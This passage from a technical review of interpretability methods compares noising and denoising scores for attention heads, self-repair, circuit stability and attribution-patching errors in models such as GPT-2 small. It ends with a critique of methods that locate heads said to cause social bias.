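where the curvature is taken over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the head writes the same thing on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if the later layers simply add the effects of the two changes, as linear layers would. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

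Transformers compiled from small programs mostly meet the third condition, since each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such models. Compiled models are therefore a weaker test of scoring methods than they appear, since a method may find the right components only because the direction of patching hardly matters there.

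In trained models, the direction of patching often matters a great deal. The next table shows how well noising and denoising agree on the ranking of a model's heads.

| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
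| IOI | All the names are replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Completing a date range | The start year now ends in "01" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | All the names are replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range | The start year now ends in "01" | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences in GPT-2 small to how similar the two prompts are. That explanation fits the IOI results better than the date task, where the correlation is 0.513 even though only two digits change. The formula depends on how much the model's internal vectors change, and a small edit to the text can change them a lot.

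In GPT-2 small, the two rankings disagree even about which heads are important. The low rank correlation alone wouldn't show this, because inactive heads weigh heavily in it.

### The heads that each ranking loses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. The table gives the effects of some circuit heads on the logit difference, with their ranks among all 144 heads.

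| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
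| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 is the most important head in the model when measured by denoising. Patching its clean output into a run on a prompt without "Mary" raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the head in a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 in a clean run improves the answer, so a researcher who used only noising would group it with the negative name movers.

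The S-inhibition and induction heads score low under denoising because the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Zhang and Nanda missed these heads for the same reason when they replaced the first "John" and "Mary". The three S-inhibition heads not shown in the table still rank 7th, 8th and 10th by denoising, but their effects are only 0.13 to 0.25.

The two rankings miss different parts of the circuit. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by denoising, but between 15 and 128 by noising. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the top 26 by noising and 14 by denoising, and 23 are in at least one of the two lists. The other three, the negative name movers and backup head 11.2, have large negative scores, so a researcher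 who ranked heads by absolute score would find them too.

This also matters for the function-vector score, which is a form of denoising because it puts an average clean output into a corrupted run. Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest scores, so they chose heads for sufficiency and then tested whether those heads were necessary. They removed many heads at once, which helps because removing a redundant head is more likely to have an effect when its substitutes are gone too.

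### Removing heads in groups

Scores for single heads don't determine what happens when a researcher removes several together. For two heads or groups of heads, A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction

In the OR circuit this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and in the AND circuit it is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. In these circuits, the cross-interaction has the opposite sign to each head's own interaction. It is positive when each head matters more without the other, as with substitutes, and negative when each matters less.

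The effect can be large enough to produce absurd-looking results. Replacing all 144 heads' outputs with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Replacing only the circuit's heads lowered the logit difference more than replacing every head did for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The explanation is that the effect of the 118 other heads reverses when the circuit is removed. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. If the intact model favors the right name by about 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured, then a model without any working heads has almost no preference between the names, whereas a model without only the circuit prefers the wrong one by more than 1 logit. Any description of the 118 heads as helpful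 or harmful therefore has to specify whether the circuit is intact.

Redundancy also occurs outside attention heads and the IOI task. When GPT-2 small completes a date range, removing its second feed-forward block lowers performance by 0.374 and removing its third lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the separate effects.

### Self-repair in other models

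Wang and colleagues first noticed the problem in 2022, when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and the model still did the task fairly well. Other researchers have since found that later parts of a model often offset the removal of earlier ones, an effect they call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit, and then how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly. In their examples, replacing one attention layer made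 a later one contribute more, while later feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, and find this somewhat reassuring because the remaining 30% is usually still visible.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the direct effect lost when a head is removed and the resulting drop in the output logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families. It was incomplete on average, but it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any single token, and sometimes the model did better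 without the head.

Part of this effect occurs without any other component responding. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Suppose that the right token's logit is 15, that a head supplies 0.5 of it, and that removing the head increases the other contributions by 2 per cent. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair, but treat the number as a rough indication. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the vector's size most, or holding the divisor fixed.

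### Backups and counterweights

The rest of self-repair can happen in two ways, which researchers can't tell apart using the usual scores. A backup does little until a researcher removes the main head, then replaces some of its effect. A counterweight pushes against the main head's effect while that head is present and stops once it is removed. In this invented example, the main head adds 3 to the logit difference in both cases.

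| Second component | Its contribution, main head present | Its contribution, main head removed | Total before | Total after | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterweight | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Self-repair is 2 in both rows by Rushing and Nanda's definition, but the effect of removing the main head means something different in each. It understates what the main head was doing when there is a backup, but correctly measures the net benefit of having the main head when there is a counterweight. In the counterweight case, the direct effect of 3 is too high.

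The IOI circuit seems to contain both backup heads and heads that compensate by suppressing less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39 per cent of self-repair when a researcher removes the name movers. These heads lower the logits of names the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. The backup heads work differently, since they don't have large negative effects before the removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar mixture in a 410-million-parameter model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the contribution of backup heads rose and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

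*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that counterweights explain self-repair in general. The researchers weakened a component's signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than removing the component. A backup that switches on only when another component fails should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 small components fitted a sloping straight line, and 52 of those 68 moved against the signal. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the same was true of seven of the ten heads they could test.

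The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch. They are weaker evidence that the components opposed the answer beforehand, because Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by the slope of its line. A backup that contributes nothing at full signal and gradually more as the signal fades has the same kind of slope. The two differ in what they contribute in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for their main examples, which do oppose the answer there. They chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

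Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative account of backups, in which a model may contain several heads that can do the same task, and the earliest does it and leaves a signal that it has been done. As evidence, they report that the IOI backup heads move names on some ordinary text, and also on IOI prompts when given the input that the name movers normally receive. On this view, a head is a backup only relative to a particular task. They also note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

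### Whether the backup heads compensate

The name "backup name mover" implies that a head becomes more important when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising each of the eight heads with the three name movers intact, and again with them removed.

| Backup head | Resembles a name mover | Interaction with the rest of the model | Noising effect, name movers intact | Change when they are removed |
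|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | −0.146 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | −0.132 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.181 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.015 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | No | −0.074 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers do not compensate when the name movers are disabled, and their effect stays about the same. Head 11.2 changes the most, pushing the output towards the wrong name in the intact model and towards the right one once the name movers are disabled.

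How Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads may explain this. After removing the name movers, they took heads whose direct effect exceeded a cut-off. A head that had contributed the same amount before the removal could pass that test, but it would be a weaker fourth or fifth name mover, not a backup.

The table also shows that a head's own interaction score is of little use for identifying its partners. Head 10.10 has a strongly negative interaction, as a head in an OR circuit would, but it overlaps with other parts of the model rather than the name movers. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction with the model as a whole but a large one with the name movers. The score sums a head's interactions with everything else, and these can cancel out.

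*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this finding. Setting the three name movers to zero lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the eight heads at their earlier outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the rise did support the answer.

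But a group of heads can compensate even when several of its members don't. The changes in the table above add up to about 1.06, and head 11.2 alone accounts for more than half of that. Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions and used zero ablation, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit together well if a few heads do most of the compensating.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed one head at a time on the intact model is guaranteed to separate a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because the two can look identical until something fails. They instead measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing a chosen set of heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the name movers as the chosen set, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with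 60 per cent for ordinary ablation. The figure was about 40 per cent when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so damage to the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

The method's weakness is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove. Also, the 94 per cent figure measures agreement with Wang and colleagues' list, so if three heads on that list don't compensate, a perfect detector of compensation should disagree with the list about those three.

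### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reject ranking heads by denoising alone because it replaces one set of errors with another. Denoising removes the interaction that noising mixes with a head's pure effect, and it restores the name movers to the top of the list. But it misses nearly all the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which supply the S-inhibition heads with information about the repeated name.

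Choosing a closer pair of prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Swapping the names makes the two directions nearly agree, but only by narrowing what the patching tests, and both directions then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. This is expected if every "John" becomes "Mary" and vice versa, because the repeated name stays in the same place and the induction heads' signal about its position doesn't change.

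No one can measure every interaction in a circuit of ordinary size. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million possible combinations, and larger models have far more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend treating the interaction as a finding in its own right. A large value indicates that a head's score depends on the state of the rest of the model, and a negative value is a reason to look for other heads that do similar work.

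This is sensible, and a researcher who has already noised every head needs only one more patched run per head and prompt. But the sign of the interaction isn't enough to identify a head's role, because the induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful, as in an AND circuit, but it makes the negative name movers less harmful. Without head 8.6, for instance, the damage done by head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these relationships apart only by removing the heads in pairs.

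### Importance as a single quantity

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if it had a large direct effect but the model compensated perfectly for its removal. One could call the head irrelevant, or important but replaceable. Both descriptions would be accurate, and no further measurement of that head could decide between them, because the first is based only on what changes when the head is removed, while the second also counts what the head does when it is present.

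They think the difficulty is manageable when the goal is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if self-repair halved their scores. Head 9.6 is a counterexample, because its noising and denoising scores have opposite signs. This happened on a narrow set of prompts, where Rushing and Nanda expect complete repair or overcompensation to be most likely. Researchers normally use this kind of prompt to find circuits.

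Noising and denoising scores disagree in the AND and OR circuits, even though both are exactly right, because noising measures whether a component is necessary and denoising measures whether it is sufficient. Their disagreement is therefore not a failure of convergent validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, which applies to different methods of measuring the same trait. If sampling error isn't the cause, a low correlation between the two scores reflects how the model is organised.

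A researcher who wants a single number could average the two scores. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed a more elaborate version in 2020, which averages a component's effect over many combinations of other components. Averaging gives redundant heads some credit, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of importance. A head in an AND circuit averages (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, a head in an OR circuit averages (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and a head that supplies half of the answer also averages 0.5. Yet disabling the head would destroy the behaviour in the AND circuit, change nothing in the OR circuit and halve the output in the third case.

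## Whether the scores repeat: new prompts, retrained models and faster approximations

A head score has a definite meaning once a researcher has chosen a metric, a corrupted prompt and a patching direction. The score may still change if the researcher uses new prompts, retrains the model from a different random start, or switches to a faster method that only estimates the effect of a patch. These are separate tests of reliability, and a score can pass one and fail another.

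### New prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. They assume that each connection between two components, or "edge", has a true average effect over all prompts of a certain kind. Researchers have only a sample of those prompts, so they average each edge's scores over the sample and keep the edges that pass some selection rule. Another sample would give slightly different averages and perhaps a different circuit.

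When exact noising scores were computed for the edges of GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean score. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Researchers average over many prompts, so this variation is less serious than the figures suggest. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean, and if the two are equal, 10 per cent. The variation is a good reason to distrust a score from only a few prompts. With larger samples, the problem is the selection rule, because a small change in the average can move an edge across the cut-off.

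To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample. They drew prompts at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, to make a new set, then searched for the circuit again. They did this 100 times and calculated the overlap between each pair of circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either). They also repeated the search with newly generated prompts and with rephrased ones. The table gives some of the average overlaps.

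| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Date range, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Date range, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Average over all reported combinations | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

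Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that rewording affects the general mechanism less than sampling noise does. But new prompts bring sampling noise too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The prompt sets probably differed in other ways. On IOI, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the resampling test, but on only 15 per cent in the test with new prompts. The results in the first column therefore partly reflect circuits that were poor to begin with.

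The overlap also depends on the size of the circuit. GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge, and excluding that score lowers the average for resampled prompts to about 0.50. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and report the average overlap, along with the coefficient of variation (standard deviation ÷ mean) of the circuit's error. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the one-edge circuit reached it in their resampling test. Small circuits can miss this cut-off because of very few edges. The two seven-edge circuits would fail, while two 20-edge circuits that share 18 edges would pass with 0.82. For head scores, researchers can use the same resamples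 to calculate a confidence interval for each head, which would be more useful than a single overlap figure.

All these results are for edges. A head can stay in a circuit while its edges change, so lists of heads are probably more stable than lists of edges.

### Changed settings

Changing the search method could alter the circuit far more than new prompts did. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one version of attribution patching found a circuit of 20 edges and another found a circuit of five, with only one edge in common. Both reproduced the model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 11 and 10 per cent of prompts respectively, so performance gives no reason to prefer either.

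Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once when searching for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete date ranges, which gave them 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 94 appeared in 30 per cent or more. A few edges appeared almost regardless of the method. The most frequent edge involving an attention head ran from head 9.9 to the output and appeared in 84 per cent of the circuits. This finding repeats very well, but nobody would have predicted it from the head's label, because head 9.9 is a name mover in the IOI circuit and date ranges contain no names.

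### What counts as the same head in another model

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds its heads' outputs together and two heads could swap places without changing the model's output. "Head 9.9 is a name mover" is therefore a claim about one set of weights. If someone retrains GPT-2 small from a different random start, there is no reason to expect head 9.9 to do the same job.

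Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which heads in two models might correspond:

- Function: they do the same thing, so disabling either has a similar effect on its model.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth if the models differ in size.
- Development: they appear at about the same point in training.
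- Relations: they work with similar components, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- Configuration: their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott regards function as the minimum requirement and the other criteria as additional evidence. Induction heads do well on most of the criteria, since researchers have found them in many models, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths.

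Trott studied previous-token heads, which are simple enough to appear even in very small models. The experiment used Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. At 16 points in each run, Trott computed each head's average attention to the preceding token on English stories.

In all four model sizes, the highest head score rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads had higher scores.

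The correlations are less impressive than they look. Correlation ignores scale, so a model whose best head rises to 0.4 can correlate perfectly with one whose best head rises to 0.9. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will also correlate strongly, so the shared timing is the more informative result.

The heads' positions were less consistent across runs. In the smallest, six-layer model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A different version of the score gave the same results for development but not for position, so the positions also depend partly on the measure. Trott stresses in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the score is purely behavioural. Without an intervention, the experiment can't show that these heads serve the same function in each model.

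In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that covers every head instead of one kind. They trained 26 types of small model, most of them 50 times each and the GPT-2 small versions five times each. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern over 100 prompts in the same layer of each other run, then averaged these similarities. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with an identical pattern in that layer.

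In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 per cent of the way through. In GPT-2 small, that range includes the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit. Stability also fell as prompts got longer. Training with weight decay, which stops weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no effect on performance.

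The contrast between layers may be exaggerated. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with many near-copies is easy to match in another run, and the method allows several heads to match the same one, so a score of 1.0 in the first layer doesn't show that each head has its own counterpart. A score of 0.70 doesn't show that a head's function is missing from the other run either, because heads with different attention patterns may contribute the same thing to the output. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it that ignores rotations of the vectors.

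A claim meant to apply beyond one set of weights should therefore be about a kind of head, for example that models of this design, trained on this data, develop name movers. Testing such a claim requires scoring the heads of each retrained model from scratch and then intervening on the highest-scoring ones. Neither study carried out the intervention step for a named function.

### Attribution patching

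Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Neel Nanda introduced it while working at Anthropic, and Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives a formula equivalent to

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient, measured in the corrupted run, is the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the products. The method needs only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, to cover every component in the model. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 30,000 times as long.

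Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Suppose a head's output is a single number, a, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and that it adds a − 0.2a² to the logit difference. The true effect of the patch is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. But the rate of change at a = 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 1 = 2.

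On the IOI task, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs and most whole layers but bad for the residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Nanda's explanation is that a straight-line estimate works best for small changes. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer, so the size of a change matters only relative to the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces all of it.

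Nanda recommended the method only for exploration, to be followed by real patching of the most promising components. Underestimates are therefore a bigger problem than overestimates, because a researcher who checks only the top of the list will miss the underestimated components. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of underestimates. When a head's attention is already almost entirely on one token, small changes barely move it, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect that attention. And when a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel out, a small error in estimating either can hide the net effect.

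### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They divide the error into a part due to curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes, and a smaller remainder:

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. In the earlier example the second derivative is −0.4, so the correction is ½ × 2² × (−0.4) = −0.8, which changes the estimate from 2 to the true value of 1.2.

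Their main finding is that this curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neurons with their local curvature alone produced errors of over 750 per cent. The full correction takes one extra backward pass. When the change is too large for a single correction, researchers can split it into several steps and correct each one.

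The next table shows the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Date range, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
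| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On IOI, the correction usually works well, although a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M. On factual recall it barely helps, and the error stays near 50 per cent after five steps. In theory, enough small steps should recover the exact effect, so either the metric changes very abruptly somewhere between the two activations, or something other than smooth curvature is responsible. Zhang and Wang measured effects on the log-probability of the right answer, which is a curved function of the logits, so logit difference might have given smaller errors.

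Large errors in the scores don't always change the list of heads much. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects on IOI. One head it badly underestimated was 4.11, which ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction raised it to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous-token head.)

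Zhang and Wang suggest flagging such cases by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. They call this ratio a reliability score, though it predicts error and does not measure repeatability. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

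### Errors that more prompts don't remove

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of attribution patching's errors are systematic. When it overestimates a component on one prompt, it tends to overestimate that component on other prompts for the same task, so averaging over more prompts does not cancel these errors out. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error.

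Suppose a head's true average effect is 0.10 but the method tends to give 0.06. More prompts will bring the average closer to 0.06. Scores from two halves of the prompts will then agree almost perfectly, but a researcher can't detect the 0.04 error from this high split-half correlation.

A consistent error is easy to correct once it has been measured. Zhang and colleagues used real patching on a few prompts, calculated the average error for each head they measured, and added it to that head's estimates for other prompts. On factual recall in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. On IOI in one of the models, it increased the error by 52 per cent. They had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large, and they suggest that the errors on those prompts were unrepresentative.

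### A check against no signal

A score can also repeat well in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of points in the brain at once.

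The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, provided that none of them scores as high as the real one.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45 per cent of the variation. The trained layers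 added only a little, though by the end of the model they did clearly better than random ones. In both cases, much of the information the probes found was already in the words, so chance was the wrong baseline for a claim about what the model had computed.

Attention-head scores should also be compared with scores from random networks, to show whether a head could rank high repeatedly without training. A random network will have only a tiny gap between its clean and corrupted runs, but some head will still account for the largest share of it, and a rule that labels the top 2 per cent of heads will label that one. Because its weights are fixed, the head may well rank high again on the next set of prompts. Passing this comparison shows only that training gave a head some role, which may not be the one its label describes. Comparing the head with others in the same trained model is a stricter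 test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also separates random error from two problems that more data can't fix. In the first, the score measures something other than what the claim is about, as when researchers treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes a property. In the second, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a network built like the OR circuit described earlier, with A and B each copying the input. If a researcher sets everything outside the proposed circuit to 0, A alone, B alone and both together each reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still doesn't decide between A and B.

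A search program that always tests A first will return B on any sample of prompts. The overlap between samples will be a perfect 1.0, but the result will reflect only the order of the search. Intervening on the full network shows that a circuit containing only B is wrong. When the input is 1, that circuit predicts that setting B to 0 will make the output 0, but the network's output stays at 1.

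## Heads said to cause social bias

Some researchers look for the attention heads that make a language model stereotype people, so they can switch those heads off. If they identify the wrong heads, a developer who trusts their findings may release a model as fairer when it isn't.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, made an early attempt to identify heads that cause social bias, mainly in BERT and GPT-2 small. They started from a standard test of bias, which compares how close a model's vectors for words such as "emotional" are to its vectors for feminine and masculine words. A head's bias score is the gradient of the test result with respect to the strength of the head's output. A positive score predicts that removing the head would reduce the measured bias. As another check on the label, they took sentences such as "women are emotional" from an online forum, replaced "women"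 with "men", and measured how the attention from "emotional" to that word changed. On average, this attention fell in heads with positive scores but did not change significantly in the others.

### How DiffHeads chooses heads

A newer method, DiffHeads, scores heads on answers that the model writes freely. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, developed it after comparing two ways of asking questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." One prompt asks for a direct answer without reasoning, and the other adds "Let's think step by step". Across eight models, an average of 51.8 per cent of direct answers were unfair, against 9.4 per cent of step-by-step answers. Han and colleagues suggest that a few "bias heads" produce the unfair answers and lie dormant when the model reasons. The method has five steps:

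1. Ask the model each question in both ways.
2. Have another language model label each answer fair or unfair.
3. Score every head separately on the fair answers and the unfair ones.
4. Select the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones.
5. Set the outputs of those heads to zero whenever the model answers a question.

The score compares a head's output with a reference vector, which is the average of the model's internal vectors for the first few tokens of the answer:

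score = average over the answer's tokens of max(0, output · reference)²

If the products for three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the score is (4 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67. A head scores high if it writes strongly in the direction of the answer's opening words. The formula has no term for bias, so the connection to bias has to come from the labels.

The labels depend heavily on whether the model refuses to choose. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is fair if the model refused or gave a fair explanation, and unfair if it clearly chose a group or included unfair content. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered that, according to research, women are more likely to take on caregiving. The judge acknowledged that the explanation was nuanced but labelled the answer unfair because the model hadn't refused to choose.

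The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were unfair before and after Han and colleagues masked the heads. In the two-turn version, they split the question across two messages.

| Model and dialogue | Intact | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
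| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

These reductions are large. Han and colleagues say the models' other abilities were almost unaffected, although Llama's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 52.1 per cent on a knowledge test and from 86.3 to 82.1 per cent on maths problems.

The evidence that the heads are dormant during reasoning is much weaker. Han and colleagues masked heads in Qwen's last layer and plotted the absolute change in unfairness, so the plot doesn't show whether unfairness rose or fell. Masking the heads linked to unfair answers changed unfairness by up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 points for step-by-step answers. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, masking them should have had little effect on the step-by-step answers. The paper's text also describes both changes as increases, but masking heads that cause bias should reduce unfairness.

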